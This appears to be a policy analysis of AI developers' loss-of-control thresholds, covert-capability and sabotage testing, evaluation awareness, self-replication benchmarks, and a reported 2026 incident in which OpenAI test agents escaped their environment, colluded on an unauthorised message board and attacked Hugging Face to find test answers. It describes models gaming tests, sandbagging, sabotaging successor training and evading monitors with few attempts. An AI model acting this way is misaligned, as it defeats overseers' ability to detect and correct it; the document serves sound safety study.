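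The lower tier also has weaker procedures. Google sets alert thresholds only for its critical levels and requires a safety case only when a model reaches one of them. Google says it aims to inform governments about a model that poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but this aim also applies only to critical levels.

Google can also accept the risk if it judges that a model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed to cause significant harm through misalignment. A capability threshold was supposed to make this judgement about intent unnecessary. Google may have little choice once it can no longer argue that its models are incapable of such harm. But under version 2.0, the case for safety had to hold even if the model was hostile, whereas now Google can rely on evidence that it isn't. That evidence is least reliable for models that can fool their testers, which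 are also the models for which Google most needs it.

For severe harm, version 3.1 relies on the research acceleration and automation levels. The GovAI commentary suggests that Google merged AI research and misalignment into one risk domain because they involve similar threats and safeguards. This makes some sense, because a model that does much of a company's research has many chances to interfere with it. Google had also already written in version 3.0 that research ability may indicate a greater ability to undermine control.

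However, a model could be excellent at evading monitors but mediocre at research. If Google put such a model in charge of internal security, it could do great damage without approaching either research level. Google also made the acceleration level less precise in version 3.0 by dropping version 2.0's example of a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress.

The GovAI commentary calls the new tracked level "notably vague" and notes that Google does not say which evaluations it would use to decide whether a model has reached that level. Two experts could disagree about whether the same results rule out a model "significantly undermining" control. The commentary describes this level as arguably the most important tracked level to get right.

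### Anthropic: reliance, access and irreversible sabotage

A model that nobody uses could reach Google's tracked level, but not Anthropic's threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". To meet that threshold, AI systems must satisfy four conditions:

- People rely on them heavily.
- They have extensive access to sensitive assets.
- They have at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals on their own.
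- They have at least a moderate capacity for subterfuge.

Together, these must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. A model that Marlow used only to answer customers' questions would not qualify, but the same model might if Marlow gave it control over training its successor.

The sabotage need not hurt anyone when it happens. Suppose Marlow's model selects the training data for the next model and lets through a few thousand documents that teach it to ignore certain safety instructions. Nothing visibly goes wrong, but the next model helps to train the one after it, and the flaw spreads. In the near term, Anthropic expects the threshold to apply mainly to cases like this inside large AI companies, where systems could manipulate the training of their successors or the evidence about their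 safety. Later, it might apply to AI systems in government.

Anthropic notes that irreversible sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed, presumably because people can usually repair damage they know about. Sudden escape is an exception, since people might notice an agent copying itself across the internet and still be unable to stop it.

The threshold covers systems that could do this "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently". It therefore applies whether an employee has tampered with a model or training has accidentally given it a harmful goal, and Anthropic doesn't have to find out which happened to apply it.

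#### What crossing it requires

Anthropic recommends that any developer whose systems meet the threshold make a strong argument that those systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first, the argument can be fairly simple and rest mostly on the systems' limited capabilities. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to combine several kinds of evidence and protection. They could divide up access and review code, show that models can't commit sabotage unnoticed, monitor or restrict internal use, and gather evidence that models are not inclined to deceive people.

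These are recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet them but does not guarantee it, partly because AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. It does commit to describing its systems' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall level of risk in its Risk Reports. Crossing this threshold therefore obliges Anthropic to explain itself publicly, but not necessarily to pause.

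The threshold's main weakness is that "highly", "extensive" and "moderate" have no agreed values, so Marlow's managers could argue at length about whether they rely on a model heavily. The threshold's strength is that it reflects how people use a model, so a model can cross it when that use changes.

None of Anthropic's four current thresholds is specifically about self-replication. Its first policy, in 2023, had a threshold that automatically triggered stronger safeguards if a model could copy itself and adapt. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint that would only prompt further evaluation and faster preparation, because it no longer thought these abilities required the stronger safeguards at the levels it had first considered.

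### OpenAI: categories without thresholds

OpenAI has also moved self-replication out of its main tier. It is now one of five Research Categories in the OpenAI framework, alongside nuclear and radiological threats and three others that bear on control:

- **Long-range Autonomy** is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. It includes tricking people where necessary.
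- **Sandbagging** is behaving so differently in tests that the results no longer show what the model does in real use.
- **Autonomous Replication and Adaptation** is the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and break the law in ways that together cause severe harm.
- **Undermining Safeguards** includes deceiving people, colluding with the models that oversee it and planting weaknesses in safety software over time.

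#### What research status means

OpenAI sets thresholds, tests and required safeguards for each Tracked Category. For a Research Category, it promises only to learn more about the threat, improve its measurements and share summaries of its findings where feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group periodically reviews the results and can recommend changes. A Research Category does not itself require OpenAI to delay a model's release, even if the company finds that the model could keep itself running on rented servers for months.

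OpenAI puts a capability in this tier either because it does not yet know how to measure it rigorously, or because the capability may cause no direct harm but weaken the safeguards against other dangers. The second reason applies to sandbagging and undermining safeguards, but it is a weak argument for treating them less strictly. A model that hides its abilities may harm nobody directly, but it makes the test results for every Tracked Category less trustworthy.

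OpenAI lists "potential responses" for each category. If a model has reached High or Critical in any Tracked Category, OpenAI could respond to long-range autonomy by requiring a report on its safeguards against misalignment. If OpenAI discovered that such a model was able or inclined to undermine safeguards, it could require the safeguards to withstand this. The listed response to self-replication is to make it a Tracked Category.

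Cybersecurity is the only Tracked Category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, as AI Lab Watch points out. OpenAI requires these safeguards before it uses a model at the High level internally on a large scale, because a model that is skilled at hacking and can act alone for long periods might bypass the company's sandboxes and monitoring. That would compromise OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk.

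OpenAI's definition of self-replication excludes models that also use capabilities from the Tracked Categories. Marlow's escaped agent, which exploited a software flaw and stole a password, would therefore fall mostly under the cybersecurity thresholds. The research category covers only agents that survive by other means, such as earning money and renting servers under a false name.

#### New requirements outside the framework

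These provisions became more urgent in August 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its model Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) the need for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

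By then, OpenAI required monitoring of any model at least as capable as its existing model Sol whenever it used reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the model or ran evaluations that involved tools. For Astra, it required monitoring of all use with tools. The Sol requirement works much like a capability threshold for control, although it isn't one of the framework's thresholds. It is easier to apply than Google's tracked level, because OpenAI only has to compare a model with Sol, not decide whether the model could undermine its overseers. But general capability is only a rough guide to that risk, and the requirement might not cover a weaker model that is unusually good at stealth.

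In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains to regulators how the company's practices meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It covers loss of control among other risks, but the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how OpenAI manages the most serious risks.

### Slow and sudden losses

Most of these thresholds and categories concern abilities that a model would need for a sudden escape. They are less suited to slow erosion of control, unless a model causes it. For example, a stealthy model could add one small flaw to the safety software each month, and a capability threshold could give warning of that.

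Anthropic's threshold is the only one that people can cross just by relying more on a model, but it addresses sabotage and not people's loss of understanding. Marlow could satisfy Anthropic's recommendation with excellent evidence that its research system would never sabotage anything, even if its staff could not judge the system's work.

| Threshold or category | What it is set on | Could it register a slow loss? | Could it register a sudden loss? |
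|---|---|---|---|
| Google 2.0 and 3.0, Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 | Capability | Only if the model causes it | Yes |
| Google 2.0 and 3.0, Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 | Capability, relative to monitoring | Only if the model causes it | Yes |
| Google 3.1, Stealth and Situational Awareness | Capability, though low propensity can make the risk acceptable | Partly, through repeated assessments of high-risk internal use | Yes |
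| Anthropic 3.4, high-stakes misalignment | Reliance, access and capability | Yes, if sabotage is plausible | Only if people already rely on the system and give it extensive access |
| OpenAI, Long-range Autonomy | Capability; no threshold yet | No | Yes, if OpenAI sets a threshold |
| OpenAI, Sandbagging | Capability and propensity; no threshold yet | Not directly, but it shows that other tests are unreliable | Not directly, for the same reason |
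| OpenAI, Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | Capability; no threshold yet | No | Yes, if OpenAI sets a threshold |
| OpenAI, Undermining Safeguards | Capability and propensity; no threshold yet | Only if the model causes it, and OpenAI sets a threshold | Yes, if OpenAI sets a threshold |

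## Testing for covert capability and hidden misalignment

To apply a threshold for stealth or sabotage, a developer has to find out what a model could do in secret and, as far as possible, what it would do. Google DeepMind has published tests of what models can do. Anthropic combines such tests with evidence about how its models behave and how likely its staff are to catch them misbehaving.

### Google DeepMind's tests of stealth and awareness

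In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that current models were unable to scheme, meaning to pursue unintended aims covertly. Based on earlier research and their own threat models, they argued that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it had both basic situational awareness and stealth at the 95th percentile of human ability. They ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness on several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. No model reached the required level of either ability.

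A scheming model would need both abilities, so a developer only has to show that one is missing. For example, a model might know which employee reads the logs but be unable to act without that employee noticing. In 2025, the researchers had evidence that both abilities were missing. Once a model gains one, the developer's case depends entirely on showing that it lacks the other.

Other laboratories can run the same tests because Google DeepMind made them public. But the tests are proxies for real deception. A model that fails an easy proxy would almost certainly fail at real deception, but a model might fail a proxy that is unlike real deception and still be able to deceive. A model could also fail on purpose, though it would have to recognise the test and hide its ability, which are the skills the researchers were trying to measure.

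The 2025 standard is also higher than the Tracked Capability Level that Google adopted in April 2026. The researchers asked whether a model was as stealthy as the top 5% of people, to rule out severe harm. The tracked level concerns significant harm and requires only enough stealth to get around basic oversight. A model at the 80th percentile would fall short of the 2025 standard but might well have reached the tracked level.

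Google has published little about misalignment in its later models. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still described the company's approach to this risk as exploratory. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, criticises the Gemini 3.1 system card for offering no substantive analysis of loss-of-control risk, though the card acknowledges some related concerns. Google is not known to have publicly declared that any Gemini model has reached the tracked level. This doesn't show that every model is below it, because Google's stated aim of informing governments covers only the critical levels.

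### Anthropic's tests of covert ability

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) described the model as far ahead of its previous best model on many benchmarks. *Covert Capabilities*, a summary of the card's results, reports that the model was much less impressive at working in secret. One test, SHADE-Arena, gives a model an ordinary task and a hidden second task, which it must complete without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded in 5.4% of attempts on SHADE-Arena and 1.2% on another benchmark. Prompts that encouraged it to attack selectively did not improve its overall results.

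Testers also gave models a secret password and told them never to reveal it, even in their written reasoning. An investigator then questioned them for more than 100 turns. After 120 turns, Claude Opus 4.6 still kept the secret in about 20% of conversations. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.5 had almost always revealed it by turn 60 to 80, and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 by turn 30.

Mythos Preview is more capable than Opus 4.6 but kept secrets less well, which is reassuring because it suggests that covert skill does not automatically grow with general ability. But the test can't fully separate inability from reluctance, since a model with a strong habit of honesty might reveal a password it could have kept secret.

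Anthropic concluded with "moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview could not carry out complex covert tasks reliably. A model with a 5.4% success rate is unreliable, but it still succeeds about once in every 19 attempts. Whether that is dangerous depends on how many times the model tries and what happens when it fails. Anthropic discussed this question in its August Risk Report.

### How the August argument fits together

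The misalignment section of the Risk Report covers the models Anthropic had by July 15, especially Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model known only as Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 to the public. Withholding it does little to reduce the risk this section covers, since much of that risk comes from Anthropic's own use of its models.

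Anthropic considers eight ways in which a misaligned model could make a catastrophe more likely. The model could hold back effort on safety research or corrupt the research. It could plant weaknesses in code or training data for later models to exploit. It could copy itself outside the company or keep running inside it without permission. It could interfere with research at other AI developers or with decisions in major governments.

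Anthropic rated the overall risk "low". In June, Anthropic (2026) had rated alignment risk "very low" in the system card for Mythos 5, after correcting a summary that said "low". In August, it added that the evidence could still plausibly support a rating of "very low".

To assess risk, Anthropic separates misalignment it has seen from misalignment it might have missed. It divides the second group into pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour across many kinds of tasks, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in particular situations. For each type, the risk is the chance that the misalignment exists, times the harm it would cause if nobody intervened, times the chance that safeguards fail.

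| Type of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if nobody intervenes | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No estimate | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Combined with harm: low (Claim 4) | Combined with chance: low (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

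In the middle row, Anthropic has no estimate of the harm and limited confidence in its safeguards, so its case depends mostly on the misalignment not existing.

#### Claim 1: weak covert capabilities

Anthropic's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on to evaluate them and limit the damage they can do. Most of the other claims depend on this one, although it is not in the table.

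Much of the evidence for the later claims is that Anthropic looked for something and did not find it. If Marlow finds no sabotage in a year of logs, that is reassuring only if sabotage would have shown up in those logs. Claim 1 is Anthropic's reason for thinking that it would.

Support for Claim 1 comes from tests of particular skills. In an April update on the risks from Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined whether the model could reason in ways people can't read, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively. It also considered the risk of sandbagging. The first of the four limitations in the August report is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. If they do, Claim 1 would be wrong, and Anthropic would also have to doubt the clean results it cites elsewhere.

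#### Claim 2: limited harm from known misalignment

Anthropic accepts that its models sometimes misbehave. It argues that the cases it has seen are concerning but not catastrophic and mostly involve a model trying too hard to succeed at its task. It has seen no evidence of a model working covertly towards aims of its own.

On Anthropic's alignment research blog, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which leading models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, coached whistleblowers and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The mislabelling is the most relevant to Anthropic's threat model because, if a developer used those labels to train its next model, a small dishonest act could affect that model's behaviour.

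In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Musheno places current cases between accidental harm and lasting hostile aims. Nobody has shown that a model can hold a stable goal of undermining human control, rather than undermining it only when a particular situation seems to call for it. This supports Anthropic's view that known misalignment is not yet catastrophic. It is less reassuring for a model with extensive access, because a single act of sabotage can do lasting damage even if the model has no lasting goal.

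Anthropic attaches two caveats to the claim. Sandbagging is inherently hard to detect, so there may be more of it than anyone has noticed. Also, when Anthropic published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident in which Mythos 5 misbehaved during a cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models. That review was still planned when Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) in September.

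#### Claim 3: no hidden, pervasive misalignment

Anthropic gives four arguments for its claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed:

- **Earlier models:** Anthropic trained its previous models in similar ways and never saw such misalignment in them.
- **Deliberate attempts:** Researchers at the company have trained models to be pervasively misaligned. The resulting behaviour was not subtle, and Anthropic doubts that ordinary training would produce anything so extreme.
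- **The training itself:** Anthropic thinks it somewhat unlikely that the particular methods it used on these models created the problem, because bad behaviour would probably have appeared during training as well as afterwards.
- **The alignment assessment:** Before release, staff run a broad set of behavioural tests, which Anthropic believes would have given many chances for such misalignment to show.

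None of these is conclusive alone. Anthropic says the second and third make hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely", and it became less confident in the second after the Hugging Face incident. The overall conclusion that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" is based on all four together.

Having four arguments helps less if they could all fail for the same reason. If one in five secretly misaligned models would pass each argument, and the arguments were independent, only one such model in 625 would pass all four (5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625). But if a model passed one because it was good at hiding its misalignment, it might pass the others the same way, and the figure could stay close to one in five. The arguments from earlier models and from the alignment assessment are especially vulnerable to this, since both assume that Anthropic would have seen the misalignment. The argument about deliberate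 attempts is more independent, but a model that people trained to misbehave may be a poor guide to one that came to misbehave by accident.

Another weakness of the comparison with earlier models, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow. If so, good behavior across many earlier generations would be weak evidence about the next model.

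#### Claim 4: rare situations

A model might behave well almost everywhere and badly in a few situations that no test includes. Anthropic uses similar arguments for this case but has less confidence in them, because rare misbehaviour leaves fewer traces. It adds that a model would have to get many steps right to cause a catastrophe by any of the eight routes, and that current models aren't capable enough to do so. Claim 4 therefore depends on limited ability as well as good behaviour, and should weaken as models improve.

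The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos Preview. The model did not begin sabotage unprompted. But when testers started it partway through a task, with earlier reasoning and actions already heading towards sabotage, it continued about twice as often as its predecessors, and in most of those cases it tried to conceal what it was doing.

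Real work could create such a starting point by accident, for example if an agent picked up a half-finished job from another agent that had gone wrong. Redwood Research warns of a related problem in which misalignment spreads between copies of a model after deployment. Shared memory could carry it from one task to the next, and developers may give models more memory as they let them run for longer. A test before deployment, in which every copy starts afresh, would miss this. Redwood Research says Anthropic's Mythos risk report is the only company report so far to discuss the problem explicitly.

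Anthropic's own list of limitations includes forms of context-dependent misalignment that are harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

#### Claims 5 and 6: catching what remains

Anthropic expects to catch a misaligned model that tries to cause repairable damage, because the model would probably need many attempts. Many of those attempts would happen where the model's work is monitored, so staff would probably detect at least one and could then find and undo the rest.

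A poor monitor will probably catch a model that attempts sabotage many times, but not one that tries only a few times. If monitoring covers 60% of a model's work and catches one in ten of the attempts it covers, each attempt has a 6% chance of discovery. Staff then have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 50 attempts (1 − 0.94<sup>50</sup>), but only about a 17% chance if the model makes three. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which would be wrong if the model had worked out which parts of its work nobody checks.

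Irreversible damage needs a different argument, because catching a later attempt would not undo the damage from a successful first one. Anthropic thinks the most likely routes to such damage are a model copying itself out of the company or running unnoticed inside it, and that its safeguards would probably stop either one before it caused a catastrophe. It considers harm from customers' use less likely than harm from its own use, partly because customers use the models less than it does and more cautiously. Anthropic also argues that sandbagging spread thinly across a lot of research is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, and that people might still catch it.

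Those arguments apply to known and context-dependent misalignment. Claim 6 is only that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model were secretly misaligned in all contexts. Anthropic's record of finding problems gives some reason for this caution. It didn't discover until August 2026 that a Claude model had gained access to an outsider's systems during a test in January.

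#### Claims 7 and 8: what the argument leaves out

The last two claims cover risks outside the table. Claim 7 is that the list of eight routes is sufficient. This is based largely on Anthropic having thought carefully and found no others, so the argument would not cover a route that nobody had considered.

Claim 8 is that nobody is likely to have made a model misaligned on purpose. Anthropic argues that a saboteur would struggle to plant a capable hidden flaw without detection, and would have little motive to plant one that caused a catastrophe. The argument about motive is weaker if the saboteur is a misaligned AI system, since its aims could differ greatly from a person's.

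### What outsiders could check

METR reviewed the Risk Report's section on misalignment separately from its section on automated research. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could therefore judge whether the conclusions followed from what Anthropic presented, but could not gather their own evidence. This is a much weaker check than METR's eleven-week investigation of research acceleration.

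Readers can see the full review because Anthropic did not use its right to redact it or veto its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments, but state that none of their conclusions changed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Thezvi summarizes that METR questioned the report's methods but affirmed that the risk is low.

METR had examined an earlier version of the case in March, when Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have helped in places. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and other materials for that review, which was more than the reviewers of the stronger models had in August.

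Anthropic also asked Claude to review the August assessment and included the result. A Claude model's approval is weak evidence that Claude models aren't secretly misaligned, though its review may well reveal a gap in the argument that people have missed.

Outsiders mostly depend on what Anthropic chooses to reveal. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found some of the new information alarming but was moderately reassured overall, because Anthropic did not have to publish it. He said this reassurance holds only if the company did not silently leave out the worst.

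### When a model recognises the test

The remaining limitation on Anthropic's list is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This is also the most serious objection to behavioural evidence.

A model's ability to recognise tests does the most harm when it recognises almost all of them. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves in 1% of other tasks. If it recognises 90% of 10,000 tests, the testers will still see about ten cases of misbehaviour and know that something is wrong. If it recognises 99.9%, it will fail to recognise only ten tests, and there is a 90% chance that the testers will see no misbehaviour. In a million real tasks that it didn't mistake for tests, it would misbehave about 10,000 times.

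Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may see no harm in an attack. The same belief can be dangerous outside the laboratory. In four incidents, testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, when they were actually online. According to Anthropic's account of one incident, quoted in a letter from the Office of US Rep. Casar, Mythos 5 correctly worked out that its action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". A model that is very alert to tests might make this mistake more often.

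Anthropic's most direct reply is that it has stress-tested its alignment assessment and believes the results are reliable even if models recognise some of the tests. This is useful evidence, but stress tests can only cover the kinds of deception that people think of.

Anthropic could also point to its evidence of weak covert capabilities. If a model can't keep a password secret for 100 turns, it would probably struggle to keep up a false character through months of testing. However, a model that behaves well only in tests just has to do as it is told and may never be asked why, while a model guarding a password has to resist a questioner who knows there is a secret.

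Evidence from real use helps more, because there is no test for the model to tailor its behaviour to. Anthropic relies on such evidence when it cites its experience with earlier models. But this evidence is available only after people have begun to use a model, and it covers only the work that somebody checks. It is also of little help with rare, high-stakes situations.

Google DeepMind's approach avoids much, but not all, of the problem by testing ability. Recognising a test is a form of situational awareness, so it is harder to argue that a model lacks this ability if it regularly recognises tests. If models keep getting better at this, developers will have to rely more on evidence that models lack stealth to make the case for inability.

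### Whether people can still read the reasoning

The clearest sign that a model suspects a test is often in its chain of thought. Testers can also use the chain of thought to tell whether a bad result came from confusion or intent. In the incident that the letter to Anthropic describes, investigators know only from Mythos 5's written reasoning that it considered the possibility of a real attack.

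Developers can accidentally damage this evidence by rewarding a model for reasoning that looks harmless. The model may then learn to write such reasoning without changing what it does. This is an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Anthropic's April update examines this risk under the name "Goodharting" in its review of how the company trained Mythos Preview.

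Reasoning can also become harder to read without any such pressure. A model may do more of its reasoning internally, without putting it into words, or write in a shorthand that people can't follow. Either change would weaken Claim 1, even if the model had no intention to deceive, because Anthropic treats readable reasoning as one of the obstacles to covert action.

Even readable reasoning may not accurately explain why a model acted. Casar's office had asked Anthropic for evidence from beyond the transcripts, and objected that transcripts alone can't settle the case of a model that talks itself out of a correct conclusion. The transcripts show that Mythos 5 described its surroundings as a simulation, but they do not prove that this belief, rather than the wish to finish its task, led it to go ahead.

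## Which warnings are meant to catch a sudden escape

A sudden escape can be over within hours, so a late warning is of little use. Signs can appear before an agent gets out, while it is at large, or only afterwards. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and that attack is a real case for checking each kind of sign.

| When | Sign | What it measures or records | What it can miss |
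|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Self-replication tests | Whether a model can obtain resources and run copies of itself | An agent that does damage without copying itself |
| Before | Cyber capability thresholds | How well a model can break into computer systems | An escape that takes little hacking skill |
| Before | Autonomy tests | How long a model can pursue a goal without help | Agents that achieve more together than alone |
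| During | Alerts at the developer or the victim | Unusual activity | Activity whose importance nobody recognises |
| After | Incident reports | Events that meet a legal definition | Events just outside the definition |

### Tests of self-replication

To spread by itself, a model would have to obtain resources such as money, copy its weights out of the developer's storage, install itself on new computers and keep running there for a long time. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built *RepliBench* to test these steps separately, with 86 tasks in 20 families. In one family, a model has to set up remote control of a network of machines.

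The first five models researchers tested could rent cloud computers, write programs that spread themselves, and copy model weights out of systems with simple security. They struggled to pass identity checks or to set up copies of themselves that kept running reliably. The researchers concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication yet, but were improving rapidly.

Later results support the second half of that conclusion. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites the latest known figures, from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and reports that measured capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. UK AISI saw no model attempt to replicate spontaneously during that time.

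A model that scores 60% could have a much lower chance of spreading across the internet. If it has a 60% chance of completing each of the four steps, and success at one step doesn't affect the next, it would complete all four in only about 13% of attempts (0.6<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.13). But if 20 agents each tried once, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 94%, unless an early failure alerted somebody.

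The tests also take place in a sandbox, with simulated payment companies and cloud providers where possible. UK AISI argues that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but does not claim that one that can would succeed in reality. The tests are therefore most useful while models fail them. As scores rise, developers can no longer use the tests to rule out self-replication or to tell how close the danger is.

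Testing a whole escape has the opposite weakness. Uuk and colleagues compare a study of many separate tasks, which suggests models fall short, with a study of a few longer scenarios, which suggests they are getting close. Neither study shows a model replicating for long without human help while also having to find resources and avoid detection.

A high score could matter even if no model ever tried to escape. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that people with few resources may soon be able to release self-replicating agents on purpose. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a threshold for self-replication, so even a perfect score would not by itself require either company to add safeguards.

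### Why OpenAI's nearest threshold is about hacking

OpenAI does have a threshold for cybersecurity, and it restated in August 2026 that a model can reach the Critical level in two ways. One is to find and develop working zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. The model must do this without human intervention and for flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". The other is to devise a novel strategy for attacking a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

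It is easier to set a threshold for hacking than for loss of control, because testers can count the security flaws a model exploits. OpenAI's self-replication category excludes models that also use hacking, so an agent that hacks its way out of a sandbox falls under the cyber threshold almost by definition.

The drawback is that the threshold measures the strength of an attack, regardless of who ordered it. A model that breaks into a bank because a security team asked it to could get the same rating as one that does so unprompted. An escape that takes little skill might not meet the threshold. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet through a configuration error, Business Today reports. A model could exploit such an error even if it were far from able to defeat many well-defended systems.

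Autonomy tests could fill part of this gap. UK AISI's tests cover precursor skills and simplified versions of AI research and self-replication. OpenAI has treated long-range autonomy as a condition for some of its cyber safeguards. In February, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to reach OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity, and critics said OpenAI had left out the required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that these safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, which it said the model had not demonstrated (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*).

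So whether OpenAI had to add the safeguards depended on an ability it has no threshold for. Five months later, its agents worked for days without human direction.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. The agents attacked Hugging Face in search of answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to Internal Model 1, a research model that the company never meant to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released, also took part.

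Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | An agent in training reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees such access and messages between agents |
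| July 4–5 | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| July 8 | OpenAI finishes its repairs, but agents regain access to the internet |
| July 11 | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
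| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help, days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents, according to KQED. OpenAI's alert came eight days after its agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers and 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access in OpenAI's timeline.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several earlier signs or failed to act on them. The most useful was probably the one in late May, when agents in training were already doing much of what they would do in July. OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance were not apparent to the leaders who handled the July 5 incident. Somebody had detected the danger, but the warning didn't reach the people who could have stopped the tests.

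OpenAI found other signs only when it reviewed its records. During a training run that contributed to Internal Model 1, agents had increasingly probed the limits of their environment and communicated without authorisation. The test also put unusual pressure on the agents, because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A developer could watch for both signs in advance, since it can count attempts to break the rules during training and knows which tasks its models have never solved.

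A self-replication test might have given no warning of this attack. OpenAI's summaries describe agents stealing credentials and data, but not copying their own weights to outside servers. The agents could do their damage while running on OpenAI's own computers.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. METR and Redwood Research published an analysis, but OpenAI limited the period they could examine. Mission Local reports that period as June 26 to July 13, while Fortune (2026) reports it as July 7 to 13. Both ranges exclude the first signs in May and the alert on July 19. The investigators also agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it investigated the incident, so the explanation for the missed warnings comes largely from OpenAI.

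OpenAI has since replayed the recorded activity through its new safeguards. Business Today reports that in the replay the safeguards raised an alert about half an hour after the escape, more than 30 hours before the breach. This is encouraging, but a replay is an easier test than a new attack because OpenAI already knew what had happened.

### Had a model already reached Critical?

Before the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol was rated High. No public rating of Internal Model 1 is known, though OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to Sol. A Critical rating would have required OpenAI to halt development.

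Several critics told Nolan that the attack seemed to meet the definition of Critical. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had met it. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, also thought the attack met a plain reading of the definition, because the agents had worked independently over a weekend and combined several zero-day exploits. But he thought this could be disputed, because the definition requires exploits of all severity levels, and the most severe kind might be one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system.

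OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. On July 28, in an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it would take the matter to its Safety Advisory Group and its Safety and Security Committee after completing its review. On August 7, it wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including Sol, as High and not Critical. It added that Astra, for which it could no longer rule out Critical, was not involved in the attack. These statements were clear about Sol and Astra but did not address the unreleased model, which Calvin had asked about.

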